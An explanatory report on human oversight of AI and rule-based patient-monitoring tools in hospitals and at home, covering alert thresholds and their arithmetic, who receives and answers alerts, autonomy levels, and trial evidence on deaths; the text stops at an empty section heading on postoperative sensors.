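# Human oversight of AI patient monitoring in chronic illness and after surgery

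## Patient-monitoring tools and the clinician's part in them

Patient monitoring is the repeated measurement of a patient's condition so that staff can notice changes and respond. On general hospital wards, it is mostly done by hand. Nurses and healthcare assistants usually take vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen) every four to six hours, and more often after an operation, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of 67 studies (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026). One set of readings takes about five minutes, and staff can miss a short drop in oxygen between rounds. At home, a person with a chronic illness may go months between appointments.

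Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. A patient-monitoring tool is decision support that follows a patient over time, using repeated or continuous measurements. Remote patient monitoring does this for people at home, sending their blood pressure, glucose, weight or symptoms to a care team. Most of these tools produce messages rather than deliver treatment, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond.

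### From measurement to action

Monitoring leads to a change in care through five steps: a measurement of the patient's body, an estimate of what it means, a message, a decision and an action. The message is usually an alert, which a tool sends to a person when a reading or score crosses a set threshold.

Martin, an invented patient aged 64, goes home five days after a surgeon removed a piece of his bowel and joined the ends. The surgical team worries most about a leak at the join, which can cause a dangerous infection. Martin wears a chest patch that records his heart rate, breathing and temperature, and each morning he answers questions on his phone about pain, nausea and eating. On his second morning at home his resting heart rate is 104, up from about 80, his temperature is 38.1 °C and he reports more pain. The software combines these into a score that crosses the hospital's limit, and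 an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse rings him, learns that he has not eaten since the day before, and calls the surgeon. Martin's care first changes when the surgeon brings him in for blood tests and a scan.

Ruth, also invented, is 73 and has heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in her body. Weight is an easily measured sign of that fluid, so she steps on a connected scale every morning. She also takes her blood pressure. Real programmes collect more. In TIM-HF2, a German telemonitoring trial, patients also recorded their heart rate, a single-lead electrocardiogram, blood oxygen and a rating of their own wellbeing each day (Haas, Hammer and colleagues, 2026, *Symptoms and causes of obstacles in AI-based telemonitoring*). When Ruth gains two kilograms in three days, her nurse receives an alert with a suggestion to raise the dose of her diuretic,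 the drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid. The nurse phones Ruth and learns that she ran out of tablets on Sunday, so her doctor renews the prescription at the same dose.

Martin's monitoring lasts a few weeks and is meant to detect one sudden event, while Ruth's may go on for years and mostly leads to small changes to her medication.

*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) covers one year of records for 174 patients with high blood pressure in a programme like Ruth's at a Rotterdam hospital. The patients took 30,184 measurements, which set off 17,293 alerts. The platform handled 13,647 of these automatically, most of them about overdue readings, and nurses handled the other 3,646. The nurses grouped each patient's alerts by day into 2,101 tasks, of which 1,626 ended in record-keeping and 475 in a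 call or message to the patient. Treatment changed 150 times, about once for every 200 measurements. This ratio is not in itself a fault, because stable patients should produce readings that need no response, but it means that the clinician's daily work in such a programme is mostly sorting.

Monitoring can fail at any step, for example if a patch comes loose or an alert arrives when nobody is looking. The Rotterdam nurses reviewed alerts only during office hours, so a Saturday reading waited until Monday. That delay might be tolerable for Ruth but would not be for Martin. *How artificial intelligence could improve the diagnosis and management* (2026), a perspective on chronic lung disease, says that for any such system someone has to define who responds to an alarm, how and when.

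### Rules, scores, learned models and agents

Monitoring tools differ most in how they make the estimate. The simplest method is a fixed threshold. In a randomised trial of a wearable patch in 747 surgical patients, nurses received an alert, after a 14-minute delay, when heart rate went below 40 or above 120 beats a minute, breathing went below 8 or above 24 breaths a minute, or temperature went above 39.0 °C. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) reviews this trial among others.

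A statistical risk score combines several readings into one number, using weights its designers set in advance. The best-known kind in hospitals is the early warning score, which estimates a patient's risk of suddenly getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), used in several countries, gives each vital sign points according to how far it is from normal and adds them up. If the total is high, ward staff may call a rapid response team, a group of hospital staff who come immediately when a ward patient is getting worse.

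How far staff can rely on such a score depends on its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. Aagaard and colleagues describe a study of 217 high-risk ward patients with continuous sensors, 24 of whom deteriorated. NEWS flagged 16 of those 24 and 150 of the 193 who stayed well. About 10% of flagged patients (16 of 166) therefore deteriorated, compared with 11% of the whole group, so a warning would not have helped a nurse identify patients at higher risk. A likely reason is that staff normally compute NEWS a few times a day, while a sensor that takes readings every few minutes gives almost every patient a chance to cross a limit.

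In a learned model, an algorithm sets the weights from the records of past patients, and it can pick up combinations and trends that no designer specified. Researchers often grade these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the event than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Scores vary widely, even within one product. For the Danish ward system WARD 24/7, one model scored 0.93 in 453 patients who had major surgery, and another, which used night-time readings from 450 such patients, scored 0.65. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that machine-learning models have not consistently outperformed well-specified statistical ones, particularly where samples were small or validation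 was poor.

Tools that use a learned model often apply a threshold too. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) proposes a system for heart failure patients after discharge in which a model would calculate readmission risk every day, and the system would alert a nurse only if the risk exceeded a cut-off that someone would still have to choose.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, a system built on the technology behind chatbots and connected to other software. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, distinguishes clinical agents from ordinary decision support by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools, and adapt their next step to the result of the last one. An agent on Martin's case might phone him, ask follow-up questions, look up his last blood test and book the scan. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not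 an intrinsic part of an agent, so a hospital that wants oversight has to build it in. The evidence so far comes mostly from technical tests and prototypes, with little study in routine care.

A buyer cannot tell from the word "AI" which of these methods a product uses. Aagaard and colleagues compared the websites of four ward-monitoring products with the research published on them up to May 2024. All four websites indicated that the product used advanced AI, meaning software that learns from past data. Of the 26 studies, 21 tested simple methods, chiefly fixed thresholds. The other five tested learning methods on two of the products, and those methods did not appear to be in the versions on sale. The products may have changed since then, as Aagaard and colleagues expected. But only 19 of the 67 studies that Shaw and colleagues gathered up to November 2025 described any AI, and some of that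 AI only removed noise from the sensor signal. The Rotterdam programme also uses preset limits. As far as published research can show, much of what companies sell as AI monitoring still works by fixed thresholds.

A monitoring tool's method affects how easily clinicians can check its alerts. A nurse can check "heart rate above 120 for 14 minutes" against the patient in front of her, but a risk of 34% from a model with hundreds of inputs gives her much less to check.

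### Approval, overrides and two kinds of error

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each of the software's decisions before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that the software acts while a person supervises and can step in. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, place both between silent deployment and automated use. In silent deployment, the software runs in the background and staff never see its output, so a hospital can test it safely. In automated use, it does the task at scale and passes on only the cases that meet set criteria. The "human" in their scheme is a member of the health system's staff, not a patient who follows an app's advice about her own tablets. They add that hospitals need not move from one arrangement to the next, and that for many uses a human in the loop may remain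 the right long-term choice.

An override is a clinician's decision to reject, change or dismiss what the tool recommends. Ruth's doctor overrode the tool by keeping the old dose, and had a good reason that the software lacked. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against reading overrides as carelessness, because the alert may be a duplicate, come at a bad moment or concern a known exception.

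Clinicians can also rely on these tools too much or respond to them too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Ruth's doctor would have shown it by raising the dose without asking about the tablets, and a nurse would show it by assuming Martin is well because no alert has come. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. It is well known but hard to measure. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly inferred it from override counts and response times. A nurse who dismisses an alert quickly may be tired, or may already know the patient.

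### Five levels of autonomy

"In the loop" can describe anyone from a nurse who reads a chart to a doctor who signs an order the software wrote. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article published in November, gives a finer scale with five levels. The examples used here, from Ruth's care, are invented.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
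|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Charts Ruth's weight and blood pressure for the nurse |
| A1, advisory decision support | Gives advice for a clinician to carry out or not | Suggests a higher diuretic dose after a two-kilogram gain |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits for confirmation | Drafts the prescription, which reaches the pharmacy only after the doctor signs |
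| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval of the individual case | Tells Ruth to take an extra tablet for three days, within her cardiologist's limits, then informs the clinic |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Adjusts several heart drugs over months as Ruth responds |

The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before release. A doctor who signs forty drafts without reading them would formally meet this requirement, but the authorisation would not be informed. At A3, the software takes delegated actions, which are clinical steps it carries out within set limits without a person approving each case. Some tools already do this,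 including AI that refills prescriptions in Utah.

The scale grades each "task-action pair" in the workflow where it happens, rather than the product as a whole. Labelling the whole Rotterdam platform "autonomous" or "assistive" would hide differences between its tasks. When a patient's blood pressure meets the target, the platform moves that patient to a new measuring schedule and sends a message about it, with no nurse involved. This looks like A3 on the scale, though the stakes are low. Drug changes in the same programme go through a nurse, and the software only informs or advises. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) similarly sorts the work of kidney-care agents by risk. An agent might watch laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, while other steps need a clinician's confirmation or must be handed to a clinician entirely.

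Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal, and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Their scale is a proposal, and independent researchers have not yet established whether two people would give the same task the same grade or whether using the scale improves care.

### What it means for a clinician to have authority

A level on the scale shows who must approve an action but not how meaningful that approval is, because "the clinician is in authority" can mean three things.

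Human oversight can mean the legal right to decide on a patient's care. Law and hospital policy give that decision to the doctor or nurse, usually along with responsibility for it, though US and EU rules approach this differently. A doctor has this right whether or not they read the monitoring tool's alert.

It can also mean that the clinician is able to disagree in practice. She needs time, enough information to judge the advice, a way to change or stop the action, and colleagues who will not punish her for disagreeing. Time can be scarce, as van Steenkiste and colleagues estimated the nurses' work at 6.2 minutes per patient per month. That may be plenty for a patient with stable blood pressure but far too little for someone like Martin. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as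 systems gain autonomy, and calls for minimum conditions beyond requiring a human in the loop.

The remaining meaning is that patients do better because a clinician took part. A clinician who has the right and the time to disagree can still make the result worse by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. The evidence is mixed. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* (2026) cites work in which people and AI together made fewer errors than either alone. It also cites experiments in which having a human in the loop made people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations but did not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In a study that Poursoltan and colleagues describe, AI and human reviewers extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the human was wrong in nearly half of their disagreements.

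This effect is also the hardest of the three to observe. High agreement between clinicians and a tool may reflect good advice or insufficient scrutiny. Checking alerts against serious complications can also misclassify useful alerts. Suppose an alert prompts Martin's nurse to call early, the surgeon treats a small infection, and Martin never becomes seriously ill. That alert will be counted as a false alarm. To measure how much such alerts help, researchers have to compare patients like Martin with similar patients whose nurses got no alert, ideally assigning patients to the two groups at random.

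## How a reading becomes an alert, and who has to answer it

A risk score triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A typical example is the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into hospital record software from the American company Epic. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measures from a patient's record into a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers indicating a higher risk of death, cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). Epic supplies the formula, but local staff at Stanford Hospital, where the study took place, chose 65 as the alert threshold.

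### The arithmetic of a threshold

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of true events that set off an alert. Specificity is the share of uneventful cases that set off none. Neither rate gives a nurse the chance that the alert in front of her is right. That chance is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, which here means the share of patient-days on which a patient really does deteriorate:

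positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A ward with 50 patients over 20 days has 1,000 patient-days. If the prevalence of deterioration is 2%, patients deteriorate on 20 of those days and stay stable on 980. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity sends 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Only 16 of its 114 alerts (14%) are right, although its sensitivity and specificity both sound high. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because stable days are so much more common.

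The same tool can run with a looser or stricter threshold. The rates in the top and bottom rows below are invented, but the trade-off applies generally.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Events caught | Events missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 80% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 10 | 10 | about 20 | 34% |

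Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes about four-fifths of the false alerts, but six more patients deteriorate without a warning. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how often patients deteriorate. On a ward where they do so on only 0.5% of days, the middle threshold would produce four true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a threshold tested on one kind of ward will work on another.

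Hospitals have made this trade-off differently. At Stanford, alerting at a score of 65 gave a sensitivity of about 20%, meaning that about four in five events came without an alert, and about four in five alerts were false. Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk of dying on the ward or moving unexpectedly to intensive care within the next 12 hours reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) reports a sensitivity of 49% for this system, with one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

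Staffing also affects the choice of alert thresholds. DIHI, the innovation institute of Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, described in April 2026 how one of those hospitals was preparing to use a new deterioration model. From January to March, the software ran without paging anyone and logged 119 notifications in five departments. The team planned to set the thresholds based on those results and the number of alerts its nurses could handle.

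The worked case also assumes one alert per patient-day. Duke's software recalculates every 20 minutes, so a patient who stayed above the threshold could set off 72 pages in a day. To prevent this, each page blocks further ones about the same patient for six hours. The interval was originally four hours, and the nurses who answer the pages helped lengthen it.

Positive predictive value also leaves out timing. An alert counts as correct if the patient deteriorates, even if staff noticed the problem hours earlier. In the 30-bed Minnesota unit described in *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025), clinicians had typically acted several hours before the Epic index crossed the threshold. Epic's separate model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already worried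 about. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), its reported success rate in identifying high-risk patients was 87%, but this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

### Who receives the alert

Suppose Martin, the invented patient recovering from bowel surgery, had crossed the threshold before he left the ward. The hospital could send the alert to his bedside nurse, his doctor, a nurse in another building or the rapid response team.

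The bedside nurse can look at him within minutes, and she may know that he has just walked back from the bathroom, which would explain a fast pulse. She is responsible for the next step, but she usually cannot order the scan, so she has to persuade a doctor. She also has other patients and receives every false alert about them. Duke tried this approach with an automated version of NEWS, the points-based early warning score. DIHI reports that it did not reduce deaths or unexpected moves to intensive care, and that it caused significant alarm fatigue. Escobar and colleagues, summarizing the Duke research, note that the ward nurses largely ignored the score.

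The Minnesota unit made the charge nurse, who runs the shift, responsible for answering alerts, and showed them as coloured icons in the record instead of pop-up messages. The charge nurse was supposed to assess the patient at the bedside and call for help if necessary, but charge nurses recorded seeing the alert in only 18.6% of cases. Stanford alerted the nurse and the doctor together and told them to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. This gives the two people who need to agree a reason to talk, but makes neither of them solely responsible for the next step.

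A hospital can instead ask the treating doctor to confirm or dismiss each alert. The best-known example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a learned model for sepsis from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Published response rates for most other systems ranged from 6% to 45% unless the hospital employed dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

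One likely reason for the high response is that, after feedback from clinicians, the designers held each alert back until the record contained a sign of organ damage, which gave the doctor something to check. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals and found that they cared more about being able to verify an alert at the bedside than about understanding the model. But waiting for a sign of organ damage delays the warning. Relying on the doctor also fails when the doctor is busy, because nobody else is responsible for the decision. More than a quarter of TREWS alerts had not been evaluated after three hours, which is a long time in sepsis.

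The confirmation step also shows how much a tool's apparent accuracy depends on who judges it. Smith's American Medical Association article, *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, reports that researchers later identified 9,805 sepsis cases and that TREWS had flagged 82% of them, or about 8,000. The percentages above imply that clinicians confirmed about 10,700 alerts, so doctors and researchers evidently differed on what counted as sepsis.

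During Kaiser's pilot at two hospitals, ward staff could see the scores on their screens. When Kaiser extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it took the scores off those screens and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses working remotely (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). In Martin's case, the remote nurse would read his chart and ring the hospital's rapid response nurse, who would examine him and contact his doctor. The doctor could then start treatment, move him to intensive care or, with a patient near the end of life, ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse would keep following the chart to make sure each step happened.

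Ward staff never see the alerts that the remote nurse filters out, and one person remains responsible until the case is closed. The rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. The 21 hospitals had about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day each. The weak points are the number of handovers, the remote nurse's reliance on the chart, and the cost. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many hospitals could afford the arrangement, since Kaiser spread the expense over 21 hospitals.

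The alert can also go straight to the rapid response team. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, does this when a patient reaches the highest-risk category of the Epic index. Duke now does something similar, and its main hospital sends 8.7 pages a day to the charge nurse of a dedicated response team. The page gives the patient's record number and bed, the word "HIGH" and the time of the prediction, but not the reason for the prediction, which the team hopes to add. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who receives the page reads the chart and briefly examines the patient. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls a rapid response and meets the senior doctor. If the nurse is only concerned, she tells the ward nurse and the doctor on call. In both cases she visits the patient again over the next 24 hours.

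Here the team is responsible for assessing the patient, while the treating doctor usually remains responsible for treatment. The team has the skill to act, but it is a scarce resource and does not know the patient. At a positive predictive value of 14%, it would make about seven visits for each patient who was actually deteriorating.

### What happened to patients

Early results were mixed. Escobar and colleagues describe a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which a rapid response team received automated alerts. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change.

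The Kaiser programme looked more successful. It started at the 19 hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospital stays before and after it began. Staff received the alert in 15,487 stays in which a patient crossed the threshold. In another 28,462, a patient crossed it before the programme had started at that hospital. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients with alerts had died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment for illness, age and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the alerts, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 10% to 22%.

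The comparison was not randomised, and Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals started on practical grounds. Escobar and colleagues also looked for changes in how often staff measured vital signs, what treatments they gave and what patients' resuscitation orders said. They found no clinically significant differences, so the records do not show how the alerts might have saved lives. They concede that a general change in the hospitals' culture might explain the result.

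At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues used the alert threshold as a natural experiment. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is much like one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only a score of 65 or more sent an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at 65 is therefore probably an effect of the alert and the meeting that followed. Among 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, they estimated that the alert reduced the chance of a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. Before the programme began, outcomes showed no such change at 65, which supports the finding. The estimate for deaths was close to zero and too uncertain to rule out a benefit or a harm.

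The largest study of the Epic index, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals and compared those treated before and after the alerts began. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. These figures come from Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a statement from the university involved.

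The fall in deaths is large, but a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes in those years. The unadjusted percentages correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk. This suggests the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with, and adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

The two studies of the Epic index also treat rapid response calls in opposite ways. The Stanford study counted fewer calls as a success, because a call meant the patient had already become seriously ill. At RWJBarnabas, the alert was supposed to help by prompting more calls. A change in the number of calls or transfers is hard to interpret by itself, so deaths are the safer basis for comparing programmes.

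CONCERN, a tool from Columbia University, has the strongest randomised trial result on deaths. Its signal comes from nurses. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that a worried nurse checks on a patient more often, takes more measurements and writes more comments, which colleagues seldom read. A blood test at two in the morning can be informative whatever its result, because somebody thought it was necessary, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. CONCERN learns these patterns and shows each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. Every nurse and doctor on the team sees the icon and can open a page that explains it.

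Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Over a year at each of two health systems, they counted 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without it (0.95%). According to NEJM Journal Watch, that difference amounts to one death avoided for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with the icon. Patients with the icon were also about 25% more likely to move unexpectedly to intensive care, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier rescue.

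This may overstate the benefit. The usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group nine, which would raise the number of deaths under usual care. The 36% figure accounts for this, but the one-in-250 figure does not. The analysis also followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later was counted as a transfer, not a death. The CONCERN group had more unexpected transfers, 505 against 377, so the count may have missed more deaths in that group.

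SCREEN, a trial at five Saudi hospitals published in *JAMA* in March 2025, tested a much simpler tool. It sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward began with the software running silently and the researchers randomly chose the date when its nurses and doctors would start to see the alerts. According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, the trial covered 60,055 patients, and 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, against 3.1% on wards where alerts were still hidden. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts, with a confidence interval from 7% to 23%.

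The benefit appears only after adjustment. Adjusting made sense because the data from wards with visible alerts came later on average, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of their patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the result depends on whether the statistical model handled those changes correctly.

Nurses acknowledged 73% of the SCREEN alerts and doctors 72%, compared with about 12% on wards where the alerts were supposed to be silent. (Some patients had moved between wards.) More patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% against 6.8%), but most acknowledgements led to neither fluids nor a test of lactate, a blood marker of sepsis, in that time. There were also signs of harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were more likely to have an emergency call for cardiac arrest, to start dialysis and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*,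 a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from screens showing how patients' risk was changing over time on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The trial randomised 10,422 visits by cluster to have the display or not. Staff received training but no instructions on how to respond. The score did carry information, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital for 6.8 days, against 3.4 for others.

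The clinicians also moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to move towards the displays. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to drop the moved patients from the analysis, which weakened the randomisation. The staff apparently thought the display was useful, at least for the patients who worried them most.

### Why some programmes changed outcomes

| Study | Comparison | Who saw the output | Expected response | Deaths |
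|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues (Kaiser) | Hospitals before and after a staggered start | Remote nurse | Chart review, then bedside assessment by a response nurse | 16% lower risk |
| Gallo and colleagues (Stanford) | Patients just above and just below the threshold | Nurse and doctor | Joint meeting with a checklist | No clear change |
| Rutgers Health (RWJBarnabas) | Before and after | Rapid response team | Assessment by the team | 18% lower odds |
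| Rossetti and colleagues (CONCERN) | Randomised units | Whole care team | Nothing beyond existing rules | 36% lower risk |
| Critical Care Reviews (SCREEN) | Randomised start dates for wards | Nurses and doctors | Sepsis assessment | 15% lower risk, only after adjustment |
| Keim-Malpass and colleagues | Randomised clusters | Ward staff | None specified | No improvement |
| *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts* (Minnesota) | Before and after | Charge nurse | Bedside assessment | No clear change |

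A common explanation is that alerts help when a named person has to respond. The Kaiser, RWJBarnabas and SCREEN results fit this explanation, as does the lack of benefit in Virginia. In Minnesota the charge nurse had a formal duty to respond, but the low rate of acknowledgement suggests that this duty had little effect in practice.

CONCERN does not fit this pattern. It had the largest reported effect on deaths, even though it was a passive icon with no new duty attached and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. The icon may have alerted doctors to nurses' concerns that they would otherwise have missed, whereas the Minnesota icon usually appeared after clinicians had acted. If so, a tool needs either to give clinicians new information or to make sure that somebody acts on what is already in the record. Nobody has tested this directly, and the way the CONCERN trial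 counted deaths may account for part of the difference.

The Minnesota and Virginia studies could also have been too small to detect a reduction in deaths of the size reported at Kaiser. The Minnesota study had 301 high-risk patients and the Virginia trial 10,422 visits, while the SCREEN researchers calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%. The Virginia trial is good evidence against a large benefit from that display, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

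### Separating the model from the staff response

How much of the benefit came from the model matters to hospitals buying the Epic index, because the purchase does not include RWJBarnabas's response teams. The RWJBarnabas researchers credit most of the benefit to the whole programme, which included staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the response team. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Gallo and colleagues likewise say they tested a package, not the score alone.

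*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that in the TREWS results, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when an alert went unaddressed. Smith reports that doctors also ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours sooner for patients whose alert they confirmed within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the comparison is between quick and slow responses, and doctors may respond fastest when the diagnosis is plain and the treatment straightforward. Adjusting for severity corrects for this only to the extent that the record includes what the doctor saw.

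A Korean trial of a cardiac-arrest alert has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) grouped 2,906 patients with alerts by whether clinicians reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of patients who received this response and 2.07% of those who did not. The difference may reflect the value of responding, but it cannot show what would have happened without the software.

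Programmes with very different software have also reported similar reductions in deaths. Deaths fell by 16% with Kaiser's model, which used laboratory results, vital signs and patients' other illnesses, and by 15% with SCREEN's three-sign rule, which was not learned from data. A learned model that uses four vital signs was also associated with 15% fewer deaths when three other Korean hospitals introduced it in stages, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), which covers 164,761 admissions. An older British system simply relayed abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) reported that deaths fell from 8.1% of patients before its introduction (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% afterwards (147 of 2,263).

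The richer models did not do clearly better than the simple rules, as they should have if better prediction were the main cause of the benefit. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals and patients differed and most of these studies were not randomised. Some of the similarity could come from a shared bias, such as hospital care improving over the same years. But the similar results fit the view that much of the benefit comes from getting a skilled person to the bedside sooner, and that a fairly crude signal may be enough for that.

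CONCERN comes closest to showing that the model itself helped, since the icon was the only planned difference between the two groups of units. But the trial compared the icon with no icon, so a simpler score shown in the same place might have worked as well. Testing this would require two groups of wards with the same response team and the same number of alerts a day, with the learned model choosing the patients in one group and a basic rule choosing them in the other. Such controls are rare. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* reports that a 2026 review of AI trials in heart care noted that many lacked any sham version of the AI. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a protocol published in October, describes the next large trial in this area, which will use a stepped-wedge design at several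 Korean hospitals. Randomising the start dates should give firmer evidence on whether the alerts and the response together prevent harm.

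## Monitoring patients after surgery

Software that scores hospital records depends on the vital signs staff have entered, and on surgical wards those entries are sparse. Monitors run continuously in the operating theatre and recovery room, but on the ward a nurse takes readings every four to six hours. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites a European study in which 73% of the surgical patients who died in hospital were never admitted to intensive care.

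### What routine checks miss

Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio measured how much nurses' routine checks miss by putting continuous monitors on ward patients and hiding the readings from staff. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, about a fifth of patients spent at least ten minutes per hour with an oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) below 90%. Nurses' four-hourly checks missed more than 90% of the episodes in which saturation stayed that low for an hour. In the other, the checks missed about half of the episodes in which mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) stayed below 65 mm Hg for at least 15 minutes.

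Infrequent checks explain only part of this. With checks every four hours, an hour-long episode has about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with one, so nurses should have caught about a quarter of the low-oxygen episodes. They may have caught fewer because a visit wakes a sleeping patient, who then breathes more deeply while the nurse takes the reading. If so, more frequent rounds would still miss some episodes.

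### From the sensor to the nurse's phone

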